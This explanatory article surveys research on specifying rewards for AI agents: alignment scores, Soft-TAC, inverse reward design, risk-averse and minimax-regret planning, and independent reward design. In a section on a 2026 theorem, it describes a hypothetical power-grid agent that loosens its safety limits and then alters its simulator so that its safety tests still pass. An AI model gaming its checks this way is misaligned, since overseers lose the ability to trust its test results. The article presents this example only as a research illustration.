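Suppose an office manager has compared ten pairs of delivery trips. The reward ranks eight pairs the same way as the manager and two the opposite way, with no ties. The score is (8 − 2) / √(10 × 10) = 0.6. If the reward instead ranked seven pairs the same way, ranked one the opposite way and gave equal returns to the trips in the other two, the score would be 6 / √(10 × 8), or about 0.67.

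The score counts every pair equally, however much is at stake. In the earlier driving example, the reward ranked a one-in-ten risk of crashing above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. If the other two options are a safe trip and a certain crash, the reward has one of the six pairs in the wrong order. It still scores (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67, although getting that one pair wrong could make the car dangerous.

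The examples also have to cover the behaviour that matters. If Alice had ranked only daytime flights, a reward with no weight for overnight flights could score a perfect 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using trajectories that look clearly different. To test how many are needed in the food-and-water grid, they scored 54 rewards with small sets of trajectories and compared the scores with those from a set of 1,200. The correlation was 0.83 with 12 trajectories, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. A correlation of 0.83 means that, ignoring ties, the set of 12 put about 91% of the pairs of rewards in the same order as the set of 1,200. A more complicated task could need many more examples.

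### Choosing between two rewards

In their 2025 study, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between ready-made rewards for the food-and-water grid. The participants first saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, which they were to treat as an expert's preferences and could look at throughout. They then chose the better of two rewards four times in each of three conditions. One condition showed only the rewards, another added each reward's alignment score, and the third added both the scores and a plot of where the rankings differed.

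| | Rewards only | With the score | With the score and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better reward | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time (apparently in seconds) | 661 | 334 | 393 |

The improvements in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not, although they look just as impressive. The p-values for the two comparisons of time with the rewards-only condition were 0.04 and 0.07. Muslimani and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025 when a study makes two comparisons. The times also exclude the work of ranking the trajectories, which somebody would have to do in a real project.

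Without the score, 55% of the participants did no better than guessing. One wrote that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess". But three participants chose correctly every time without the score, and they were faster than when they had the plot. Two others disliked having the score without the plot, because a single number wasn't enough information.

The task may have made the score look more useful than it usually would be. The "expert" ranking came from the number of steps on which the agent was fed, and the researchers used the same measure to decide which reward was better, so a participant could do well just by picking the reward with the higher score. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the worse reward also gave points for being hungry but not thirsty, the same mistake that makes an agent stand at the water and drink. None of the better rewards did this, so anyone who noticed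 the pattern could have got nearly every answer right without help.

### Tuning eight weights

The Lunar Lander study was a harder test, because participants had to find the weights themselves. Muslimani and colleagues gave all 11 practitioners the expert's choices for 15 pairs of video clips. Both groups also saw each clip's return, updated after every change to the weights. The group without the score could therefore still check whether the returns agreed with the expert's choice for each pair, but would have had to count the agreements themselves. Nobody saw a lander trained on their weights, because training takes too long for a live session.

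Afterwards, the researchers trained five landers on each participant's final weights and tested each reward with 125 landing attempts. The individual results show how few people the average success rates (63% with the score and 20% without) depend on:

| Saw the score? | Adjustments | Final alignment score | Landed on the pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 89 | 0.81 | 99% |
| Yes | 80 | 0.76 | 100% |
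| Yes | 19 | 0.75 | 60% |
| Yes | 55 | 0.73 | 17% |
| No | 8 | 0.68 | 0% |
| No | 86 | 0.64 | 99% |
| Yes | 5 | 0.62 | 100% |
| No | 21 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Yes | 16 | 0.42 | 0% |
| No | 54 | 0.41 | 0% |
| No | 79 | 0.24 | 0% |

The 20% average comes from one person who succeeded almost completely and four who failed completely. Three of the six people with the score reached at least 99%, compared with one of the five without it. If the score had no effect, a split at least this favourable would come up about one time in three. The researchers' test, which used the full success rates, found a significant difference. There is therefore some evidence that the score helped, but the true benefit could be much smaller or larger than 43 percentage points.

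The number of adjustments ranged from 5 to 89, so the difference between the group averages (44 and 50) is almost no evidence of an effect. Average workload was significantly lower with the score, by about 30% (2.8 versus 4.1, p = 0.018). The score may have made the adjustments less tiring without greatly reducing their number.

The three rewards with the lowest alignment scores all contained a weight with the wrong sign. Two rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad. The third gave it 20 points for crashing, perhaps because the expert had preferred a quick crash to a long hover when both landings failed. The score exposes such mistakes well because a reward with a wrong sign will put many pairs in the wrong order. But one of the three participants who wrote these rewards could see the score and still submitted the reward.

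The score was much less useful for distinguishing the four rewards that scored between 0.61 and 0.68, since two worked almost perfectly and two never worked. The reward that scored 0.68 failed and the one that scored 0.62 succeeded, although their weights were nearly the same. Both gave 10 points for a safe landing and subtracted 10 for a crash. But the failed reward also subtracted 0.1 points for every step on which an engine was firing, and it penalized tilting more. A lander that fires one engine for 200 steps would lose 20 points, which is the whole difference between landing and crashing. This is probably part of the reason it failed, and many experts had the same problem with small rewards adding up in the food-and-water grid.

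A high score also doesn't guarantee that the lander can learn the task. One participant set every weight to zero except the one for a safe landing. This reward scored 0.73, but only 17% of the landings were on the pad, most likely because a lander that hasn't yet learned to land gets no points to guide it.

The figures for workload and adjustments leave out most of the time and computing this method requires. At 30 seconds per pair, the expert's 148 comparisons would take over an hour, before any practitioner adjusted a weight. Someone also had to train several agents on different rewards to produce a varied set of clips. Testing the 11 finished rewards then took 55 training runs. In a real project, a designer whose lander failed would have to adjust the weights and train again.

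### Learning the weights from the same comparisons

Muslimani and colleagues concluded that tuning was still too laborious, even with the score. The designer was adjusting the weights to match a set of comparisons, and software can do that directly. They therefore developed Soft-TAC, which finds the weights that give the best agreement with the expert.

The original score isn't suitable for this. Most learning software improves weights by making small changes and following the direction that helps. A small change to a weight usually doesn't reverse the order of any pair, so the original score stays the same and gives the software no direction. Soft-TAC replaces the count with a smooth function:

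$$\tilde{\sigma} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))\big)\right]$$

Here y is 1 if the expert preferred the first trajectory and −1 if the expert preferred the second, and G is the return under the current weights. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. With α = 1, a pair ranked correctly by 0.1 points contributes 0.1, and a pair ranked correctly by 3 points contributes 0.995. A pair ranked incorrectly by 3 points contributes −0.995. The soft score is the average over all pairs, and the software adjusts the weights to raise it.

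Because tanh flattens out, a pair that is badly wrong has little influence on the next adjustment, which is useful when the expert has mislabelled it. At a difference of 3 points in the wrong direction, the slope of tanh is about 0.01. The corresponding slope for cross-entropy, the usual method for learning from comparisons, is 0.95, so the software keeps adjusting the weights to fit the bad label. In a small example with four correct comparisons and one mistake, Soft-TAC raised the single weight to about 2.3, while cross-entropy barely raised it because the mistake counteracted the correct comparisons.

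Muslimani and colleagues also prove that mislabelled pairs don't change the best reward, as long as every pair is more likely to be labelled correctly than incorrectly and some available reward fits all the correct labels. But the proof assumes that α is extremely large, and their experiments used α = 1, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to their results.

The researchers also tested Soft-TAC in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. In one test, software labelled 1,429 pairs of laps by speed, and Soft-TAC used them to learn the weight on progress along the track. It set the weight to 7.0, compared with 1.0 in the standard reward, and the average lap time fell from 276 to 271 seconds. In another test, experts ranked races from aggressive to timid, which gave 118 pairs. For the aggressive style, Soft-TAC learned a high weight on overtaking and almost no penalty for collisions. It learned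 the reverse for the timid style, and the two resulting drivers behaved very differently. In each test, Soft-TAC learned only one or two weights and the researchers kept the others at their standard values, so people had already done much of the reward design.

In Lunar Lander, Soft-TAC learned all eight weights from the expert's 148 pairs. Across ten attempts, the resulting landers reached the pad 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for cross-entropy, though the difference wasn't significant. Soft-TAC did significantly better than the practitioners who tuned without the score, and about as well as those who had it. The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because Soft-TAC used all 148 pairs and the practitioners saw only 15. Still, once the expert has labelled the pairs, there seems to be little reason for somebody to make another 44 adjustments to the weights.

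Learning the weights still requires good features and labels, and the resulting reward performs much worse than the standard Lunar Lander reward. Landers trained on the standard reward, which uses the same eight features, reached the pad every time.

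## Should a system optimise the stated reward or treat it as evidence?

A system that treats its stated reward as evidence can avoid some serious mistakes in environments the designer didn't plan for. But the benefit depends on a reasonable model of how designers choose rewards, and on how the system handles the remaining uncertainty. With a poor model, the system can do worse than one that simply follows instructions.

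In the first office building, the designer's penalty of 5 for each close pass worked as well as the right penalty of 3, so the designer had only checked that the penalty was above 2. In the second building, a robot that optimises the stated reward still uses 5 and takes an unnecessary detour, whereas a robot that treats the 5 as evidence considers a range of possible penalties.

### Inferring the true reward from the proxy

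Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this kind of inference inverse reward design. They assume that designers tend to choose a proxy reward that leads to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind, the training environment. They assume nothing about how well the proxy works anywhere else. The method has five steps:

1. The robot starts with a set of possible true rewards and a prior probability for each.
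2. The designer writes a proxy for the training environment.
3. The software works out how the robot would behave there under that proxy, and how much this behaviour would earn under each possible true reward.
4. It compares those earnings with what other proxies would have earned. A true reward becomes more probable if the designer's choice was a good one by its standards, and less probable if the choice was a poor one.
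5. The robot plans in the new environment with the updated probabilities, which are the posterior.

The comparison in step 4 uses this formula for the probability that a designer with true weights w* writes the proxy weights w̃:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big)}{\sum_{v}\exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi(v)\big)}$$

Here φ̃(w̃) is the list of average feature totals when the robot optimises w̃ in training, so w*ᵀφ̃(w̃) is the true reward that the proxy earns there. The sum runs over every proxy v that the designer could have written. The number β describes the designer's skill. At β = 0 the designer picks a proxy at random, and at high values the designer almost always picks the best one. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

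$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w^*)\,P(w^*)$$

### A case with two possible rewards

Suppose there are only two possible true rewards, T1 and T2, which are equally likely beforehand, and β is 1. The designer could have written only two proxies, which earn these amounts in training:

| | If T1 is the true reward | If T2 is the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stated proxy | 4 | 1 |
| Other proxy | 2 | 3 |

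If the true reward is T1, the designer writes the stated proxy with probability e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²), or 0.88. If it is T2, the probability is e¹ / (e¹ + e³), or 0.12. The posterior for T1 is therefore 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88.

The robot enters a new environment with two routes. Route X earns 5 under T1 and −40 under T2, and route Y earns 3 under both. If the stated proxy has the same weights as T1, a robot that optimises it takes route X. A robot that uses expected-reward planning chooses the behaviour with the highest average reward under the posterior. It takes route Y, because route X averages 0.88 × 5 − 0.12 × 40, or about −0.4. T1 is about seven times as likely as T2, but this robot would take route X only if the probability of T1 were above about 96%.

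The division in the formula stops the inference from favouring rewards that give high scores to every kind of behaviour. Suppose T2 gave 10 extra points for everything, so that the two proxies earned 11 and 13 under it. Without the division, the robot would assign almost all the probability to T2, because e¹¹ is about a thousand times as large as e⁴. The division cancels the extra points, so the posterior for T1 stays at 0.88.

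The sum in the denominator, called the normalising constant, has only two terms here. In a realistic problem the designer could have written infinitely many proxies, and the software must solve a planning problem for each term. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of proxies instead of the full set. The other compares the proxy's training behaviour with all possible trajectories, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward from demonstrations. In effect, the software treats the proxy's behaviour as β demonstrations by the designer, so a more skilled designer counts as having given more demonstrations.

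### The lava experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps where a robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 5% lava, which the imaginary designer had never considered, and the researchers counted how often the robot drove into it. They set up the problem in four ways:

- The robot had a separate feature for lava, but no lava appeared in training, so its weight made no difference there.
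- The robot had two sensors that agreed in training. On the test map, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.
- The robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements of each square. The researchers fitted the proxy to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target squares.
- A classifier first sorted each square into grass, dirt or target, and the proxy gave a reward for each category.

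A robot that combined inverse reward design with risk-averse planning did better than one that optimised the proxy reward as written. It avoided lava in the version with a lava feature, and in the version with two sensors it went to a target that both sensors recognised. Results were similar with raw measurements. The classifier version was much harder for every method, because the classifier had a good chance of labelling at least one lava square as a target.

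These experiments show that the method can work, but they don't test the assumption about designers, because no person wrote any of the proxies. In the versions with a lava feature and with two sensors, the researchers picked the proxies at random. They also chose their planning method by comparing several on those same two versions, so the results there may slightly overstate how well the method works. More importantly, the successful robot differed from the literal one in its planning as well as its inference, and the planning was essential to its success.

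### Why an average can still ignore the lava

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the average reward of a trajectory is the same as its reward at the average weights:

$$\mathbb{E}[w^\top\phi(\xi)] = \mathbb{E}[w]^\top\phi(\xi)$$

Expected-reward planning therefore swaps the stated weights for another fixed list of weights and optimises that. In the case with T1 and T2, the swap changed the route. But it does not help with a feature that never appeared in training. Every possible weight on lava leads to the same behaviour on a map without lava, so the designer's choice of proxy gives no evidence about that weight. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as the prior. If the prior is also symmetric around zero, the average weight is zero, and the robot drives through lava as if it carried no penalty.

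The delivery robot would have this problem with wet floors if the designer had tested it only in dry buildings. Suppose that in a new building the short route takes 10 minutes and crosses one wet patch, while a dry route takes 12 minutes. Each minute subtracts 1 point, and the weight on a wet patch is equally likely to be −10 or +10.

| | Wet patch is −10 | Wet patch is +10 | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
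|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, wet route | −20 | 0 | −10 | −20 | 8 |
| Longer, dry route | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 | 12 |

Expected-reward planning takes the wet route, as a robot would if its reward function gave wet floors no weight. Risk-averse planning, in the simple form Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used, scores each route by its worst case and takes the dry one.

Minimax regret is another way to be careful. For each route, the planner finds the possible true reward under which that route loses the most compared with the best available route. It then picks the route whose largest loss is smallest. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define it for policies, with V(π, r) as the value of policy π under reward r:

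$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{r}\;\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',r)-V(\pi,r)\Big]$$

This rule also takes the wet route. If wet patches are bad, the wet route loses 8 points compared with the dry one. If they are good, the dry route loses 12 points compared with the wet one. With a symmetric range and two routes, minimax regret will always favour the unfamiliar route if it is the faster one, because the robot then has more to lose by missing out. (If the planner can choose at random, it takes the wet route 60% of the time.)

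A person would find it odd to think that a wet patch might be worth 10 points, but a prior that is symmetric around zero treats a wet floor and a moving walkway the same. If the prior gave a probability above 60% that an unfamiliar surface is bad, expected-reward planning would take the dry route too. But someone would have to choose that probability, and choosing it is part of specifying the reward.

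### What caution costs

The worst-case planner would avoid a moving walkway just as it avoids the wet floor, and would lose 12 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, and note that their robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold" if it had never seen one.

The extra time the robot will spend also depends on how wide the prior is. To avoid one wet patch, it accepts up to ten extra minutes with weights of −10 and +10, and up to a hundred with weights of −100 and +100, but nothing in the designer's proxy supports either figure.

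Worst-case planning can also be too cautious when every option is bad. Suppose route X earns 20 under T1 and −40 under T2, while route Y earns 3 and −39. The worst-case planner takes route Y, giving up 17 points under T1 to gain 1 point under T2. Minimax regret takes route X, because it is never more than 1 point worse than route Y. Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret because it penalises a policy under some reward only if another policy would have done better under that same reward.

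They compared the rules on 20 random decision problems with 50 unknown rewards each. A simulated user answered yes-or-no questions about whether a particular reward exceeded a given number, and the planner chose a new policy after each answer. Policies based on minimax regret had much lower true regret than those based on the worst case. The planner could prove its policy optimal after fewer than 100 questions on average, even though about two thirds of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. However, these problems contained nothing like lava. The rewards were drawn at random from a fixed interval, so bad surprises were no larger or more common than good ones, and caution had little to protect against.

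A more technical weakness of worst-case planning is that it depends on where each reward scale has its zero. In the original case, the worst results are −40 for route X and 3 for route Y, so the planner takes Y. Adding 50 points to every route under T2 doesn't change which routes T2 favours, but route X now earns 5 or 10 and route Y earns 3 or 53. The worst results become 5 and 3, so the planner switches to X. Expected-reward planning and minimax regret still take Y, because both depend only on differences in reward between routes.

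Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dealt with this by measuring rewards against a reference point. They tried the starting state, the average features of the training behaviour, and a measure of all the reward available on the map. The average features worked best, probably because the test maps usually offered a route similar to those in training.

They also got better results when the planner took the worst case separately at each step instead of once for the whole trajectory. The software represents the posterior by a limited sample of sets of weights. With a separate worst case at each step, the planner can account for the risk of lava if any one sampled set penalises it, even if a different set penalises some other unfamiliar terrain. With one worst case for the whole trajectory, a single set would have to penalise them all.

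Asking the designer could avoid much of this loss. In the wet-floor case, the robot needs to ask only whether crossing a wet patch is worse than spending two extra minutes, and either answer reduces the largest regret to zero. *UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2013) describes software that chooses such questions using bounds on the weights, without needing a prior. It looks for the question that would reduce the largest regret most if the user gave the least helpful answer, and it stops when the remaining regret is small enough or no question is worth asking.

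### When the model of the designer is wrong

Inference can go wrong if people don't choose in the way the formula assumes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a simpler version of the problem, in which a person orders a robot to take one action at a time and sometimes makes mistakes. An obedient robot follows every order. A second robot infers the person's weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that is best on average. Milli and colleagues prove that if the second robot has the right model of the person, it does at least as well as the obedient one on average in every round. It acts exactly like the obedient robot only if the person never makes mistakes.

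The advantage can disappear when the robot's model lacks features that the person cares about. Suppose a nurse orders a robot to take a longer corridor because the short one passes a ward where patients are asleep. If the robot has a feature for time but none for noise, the order looks like either a mistake or a sign that the nurse likes long trips. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features could do worse than obedient robots, but those with extra, irrelevant features still did better.

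They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders and, for each one, finds the weights that best fit it. If the model has all the relevant features, those weights should nearly always make the ordered action the best one. If they often don't, a feature is probably missing and the robot should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, robots that used this test did better when their model was missing features and no worse when it had the right ones.

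Their results apply only partly to stated rewards, because a person who gives an order can usually see the current situation. The nurse, for example, knows about the sleeping patients. But someone who wrote a reward six months ago for a different building doesn't know what the robot is facing now, so obeying the stated reward is riskier than obeying an order.

The robot's choice can also depend on the assumed level of skill. If the robot in the case with T1 and T2 used β = 2 instead of 1, the posterior for T1 would rise to 98%, the expected reward of route X would rise to 4.2, and the robot would take it. Milli and colleagues show that if a robot uses only the best-fitting weights, its actions don't depend on the assumed skill. But T1 fits best at any skill level above zero, so that robot would always take route X and risk losing 40 points.

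Another assumption concerns the options the designer considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they noticed only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, fuller packet will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

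Freedman and colleagues simulated this problem on small maps with lava. The simulated person gave the best demonstration from a limited set, and the robot assumed the person was choosing from a different set. The median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch, so the mistake often made no difference to the robot's behaviour. Regret was worst, averaging 2.06, when the person had overlooked the best option and the robot's set also left out some options the person had considered. A single extreme case seems to account for about half of that average. In one example, the person chose the better of two poor routes. This was the worst route in the robot's set, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long trips through lava.

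Average regret was only 0.23 when the robot's set included everything the person had considered plus the better options they had overlooked. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming that the person considered too many options rather than too few. Inverse reward design already does this by comparing the stated proxy with all possible proxies. But participants in the food-and-water study by Booth and colleagues tried only about four rewards each. If the designer in the T1 and T2 case never thought of the other proxy, writing the stated one is no evidence for T1, and the posterior for T1 should be 50% instead of 88%.

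People also make the same mistakes as each other, whereas the formula treats mistakes as random. In Booth and colleagues' study, most participants made the mistake of rating how good each state was. Inverse reward design would take P25's reward, which favours never eating when the food is far away, as evidence that P25 wanted an agent that never eats. A lower β would reduce the effect of such mistakes (at β = 0.1, the posterior for T1 would be only 55%), but the robot would then learn very little from careful designers either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that they used one simple model of error and say future work should allow for systematic errors.

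### Features that nobody listed

No method of inference can find a reward that isn't among the possibilities it starts with. If Alice's flight assistant has a feature for overnight flights, it can at least be uncertain about that feature's weight. Without the feature, it can't distinguish an overnight flight from a daytime flight with the same price and layovers, whatever planning rule it uses.

Adding features helps, as it did in the simulations by Milli and colleagues. The lava experiment with 50 raw measurements also shows that a robot can sometimes avoid a danger without having a named feature for it. But a robot with many features may find something unfamiliar in almost every new environment, and with worst-case planning it could avoid most of them.

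Even when the feature is on the list, one proxy may reveal nothing about it. Mindermann and colleagues would ask Alice to choose between two rewards that both ignore layovers, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She wants a different flight, the $7 nonstop one, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that she would pay at least $2 to avoid flying overnight. Small sets of options are useful because they make her compare behaviours that she would otherwise reject without comment. They also make the normalising constant easy to compute, since it covers only the rewards in the question.

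In simulations, even randomly chosen small questions led to lower regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did, after as few as five answers. Questions chosen to be informative lowered it further. The simulated designers answered according to the same formula the inference assumed, so the results don't show whether real designers could answer such questions well.

### Can people still check and challenge the reward?

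A list of weights is easy to read and argue about. A colleague who sees that a close pass is penalised as heavily as five extra minutes can object that the penalty is too high. If the robot acts on a posterior, its route also depends on the prior, the value of β, the proxies the designer could have written, the training environment and the planning rule. Someone who asks why the robot took a particular route might have to argue about whether β should be 1 or 2, which most people affected by the robot couldn't do.

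The stated weights are less transparent than they look, though. If nobody thought about wet floors, the reward will have no weight on them, and a reader could conclude that wet floors don't matter. A posterior would show that weight as unknown. A designer could keep both advantages by publishing the stated weights with the range that the training environment supports. The robot could then follow the stated weights wherever every weight in that range gives the same route, and ask somebody where it doesn't. It would ask in the second office building, where the right route depends on whether the weight is above or below 4.

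### What a 2026 theorem proves about fixed rewards

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* makes a more general argument against optimising a stated reward. In its example, a software agent manages a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and for passing periodic safety tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid this trick after discovering it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

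The theorem compares a system's performance with two baselines. One is the best policy that uses no information about the environment or the designer's wishes, such as a robot with random controls that falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The other is a very capable system that optimises a reward unrelated to the true one, which could rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two. To stay above the threshold, the proxy r̂ has to carry at least this much information about the true reward r*, measured in bits:

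$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

V̄ and σ̄ are the average and standard deviation of the true reward when the system optimises an unrelated one. The d_KL term measures how far the threshold is from that average. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer, because the designer needs more bits to specify one. The number p_att is the highest chance, for any single outcome, that a capable system could bring it about. If that chance is one in a million, the proxy has to rank roughly a million safe outcomes before the system can expect to find one it can bring about.

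The proof relies on strong assumptions:

- The reward depends only on outcomes, and the designer fixes the proxy before the system learns about its environment.
- The system knows its environment and finds the policy that maximises the proxy.
- The true reward is independent of which outcomes are possible.
- The rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about any other blackout.

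A second theorem relaxes the last assumption, which is the least realistic. It groups outcomes into categories, where outcomes in the same category have the same reward and rewards for different categories are independent. The required information can still be enormous if every category is hard to bring about. But if the system can nearly always bring about some broad category, such as "the grid keeps running as it does now", p_att is close to 1 and hardly changes the requirement.

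The bound also depends heavily on the values plugged into it. With p_att at one in a million, V† at 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 at 0.01, it comes to about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is less than many photographs. The paper's conclusion that the amount is prohibitive rests on a rough estimate that describing a single outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes, and that the proxy would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Even the smaller figure is far more than people put into a hand-written reward function. The eight Lunar Lander weights take up 256 bits when stored as 32-bit numbers, not counting the information used in choosing the features.

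Treating the proxy as evidence doesn't automatically avoid the theorem. A posterior's average weights are also a fixed reward, and they can't contain more information about the designer's wishes than the designer and the prior supplied. The same is true if the planner scores each trajectory by its worst case. So if the robot does its inference once, before it learns about the new environment, and then optimises the result without limit, the theorem still applies under the same assumptions.

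*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* considers two ways to avoid catastrophe, one of which is to limit how hard the system optimises, for example by keeping its policy close to a harmless one or by stopping its training early. A third theorem shows that, under a mild condition, some combination of proxy and level of optimisation beats the harmless baseline however little information there is, but it doesn't give a method for finding that combination.

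The other way is to keep learning what people want while the system runs, from their feedback, their answers to its questions and the environment. The theorem doesn't cover such systems, but it doesn't prove them safe. An agent that asked the grid's engineers before loosening a shutdown limit would get the missing information when it was needed, provided the agent was still unsure whether the limit mattered.

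## Does treating stated rewards as evidence make the designer's work easier?

Treating stated rewards as evidence can make the designer's work quicker and easier, mainly because it lets the designer work on one environment at a time. In two studies from 2018, crowd workers who worked this way took about half as long on average and produced better rewards. However, they were copying behaviour that the researchers had chosen, and there seems to be no published replication. The method also produces a probability distribution instead of a list of weights, which the designer may find harder to check.

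### One reward for all environments, or one for each

Designers usually look for a single reward that works in all their training environments. Ratner and colleagues call this joint design. They propose independent design instead, in which the designer writes a separate reward for each environment and software combines them.

In the first office building, the delivery robot should take the detour, so the penalty for a close pass must be above 2. In the second building, it should take the short route, so the penalty must be below 4. A joint designer has to find one number between 2 and 4 that works in both buildings. With independent design, the designer can set a separate penalty for each building, such as 50 in the first and 1 in the second.

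The software can't just average these numbers. The average is 25.5, which would send the robot on an unnecessary detour in the second building. Instead, it applies the likelihood formula from inverse reward design to each building separately and multiplies the results:

$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_{1:N}, M_{1:N}) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, M_i)$$

Here θ is a candidate for the true weights, P(θ) is its prior probability, and θ̃ᵢ is the proxy the designer wrote for environment Mᵢ.

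Suppose the right penalty is 1, 3 or 5, with equal prior probabilities, and the designer's skill β is 1. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the designer had only two penalties to choose from in each building, one leading to each route.

| Possible true penalty | Likelihood of writing 50 in the first building | Likelihood of writing 1 in the second building | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
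| 1 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The first building is strong evidence against a penalty of 1 but hardly distinguishes 3 from 5. The second building is evidence against 5. The average penalty under the posterior is about 3.3, and a robot that plans with it takes the right route in both buildings. The designer wrote 50 rather than 5, but this makes no difference because the likelihood depends only on the route the proxy produces.

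Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that, given the true reward, the designer's mistakes in different environments are unrelated. But a designer who misunderstands a feature will probably misunderstand it in all of them, and with five environments the software would then count one misunderstanding as five separate pieces of evidence.

### Two studies with crowd workers

Ratner and colleagues first tested the method on maps with five kinds of terrain. Thirty crowd workers used sliders to set the reward for a robot crossing five maps, none of which contained every terrain. Each person worked on the maps one at a time for independent design, and saw all five together for joint design.

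Independent design took less time than joint design (p = 0.04) and led to lower regret on 100 new maps (p < 0.01). The average rating for ease of use, apparently out of 7, was 5.49 for independent design and 2.35 for joint design. Everyone did independent design first, so any benefit from practice went to joint design. But joint design may have felt worse because people had just done something easier.

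In the second study, 60 crowd workers tuned four sliders for a simulated robot arm. The sliders set the weights on the distance from the robot's hand to a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. After each change, participants could simulate the arm's movement. This time, Ratner and colleagues varied the order of the two processes, because practice had made a large difference in a pilot. Independent design was again faster (p < 0.01), led to lower regret (p < 0.0001) and got higher ratings (p < 0.0001).

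Averaged over both studies, independent design took 51.4% less time, led to 69.8% less regret and raised the ease rating by 84.6%. The ease rating rose by 134% in the map study, so if 84.6% is a plain average of the two studies, it rose by only about 36% in the robot arm study.

The ease rating is partly a second measure of time, because two of its six statements are about whether the process was fast and took fewer runs. The studies didn't use NASA-TLX or another measure of mental workload, so the evidence that the work was shorter is stronger than the evidence that it was less demanding.

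### Inference improves the reward, and division saves the time

In independent design, the designer works on one environment at a time and the software treats the result as evidence. To separate the effects of these two changes, Ratner and colleagues also applied the inference to the jointly designed rewards. This lowered regret without any change in what the participants did. Independent design still had significantly lower regret than this improved joint design, both in the map study (p < 0.001) and for the robot arm (p < 0.0001).

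The remaining difference probably came from people getting the right behaviour more often when they worked on one environment at a time. For the two office buildings, a joint penalty of 3 produces the same routes as the separate penalties of 50 and 1, so the software would compute the same posterior from either design. Joint design gives a worse posterior only if the designer fails to find a penalty that works in both buildings.

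The time saving comes from dividing the task. Inference alone saves no work, because someone who designs one reward for all the environments together does the same tuning whether or not software reinterprets the reward afterwards. But a designer who divides the task needs a way to combine the pieces, and inference provides one. The robot then planned with the posterior mean of the weights, so these results don't depend on the risk-averse planning that was essential in the lava experiments.

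### When dividing the task helps less

Ratner and colleagues ran three more experiments on the terrain maps, with 80 crowd workers in each. The average advantage was smaller (25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret) because they deliberately included maps that suited joint design better.

One experiment varied how many of the five terrains appeared on each map. Independent design had a clear advantage with three or four terrains per map, but the two processes did about equally well with two or all five. After a strict correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference in ease ratings was significant. Ratner and colleagues had expected both processes to be easy with two terrains, because each map then has only one trade-off to get right.

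The number of possible slider settings helps explain the other results. If each slider has ten positions, a joint designer with five sliders has 100,000 possible settings. With three terrains on each map, an independent designer has only 1,000 relevant settings per map, or 5,000 for all five maps. But if every map contains all five terrains, the independent designer has to search 100,000 settings for each of the five maps.

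Another experiment used three, five, seven or nine maps. Independent design led to lower regret and higher ease ratings overall, but the time saving was significant only with five maps. Joint design is still manageable with three maps, while independent design requires writing nine rewards for nine maps. A company with thousands of recorded traffic situations would need to write thousands of rewards.

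The last experiment varied how many rewards would produce the target route on a map. When many rewards work, people find one quickly. In the first office building, for example, every penalty above 2 works. If only penalties between 2.9 and 3.1 worked, the designer would have to search almost as carefully as in joint design. On maps where few rewards worked, independent design no longer reduced regret significantly.

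However, the easy maps provide the least information. Regret was lowest on maps where few rewards worked, because a reward that works on such a map must be close to the true one. A designer who chooses only easy environments will finish quickly but leave the software with a wide range of possible rewards.

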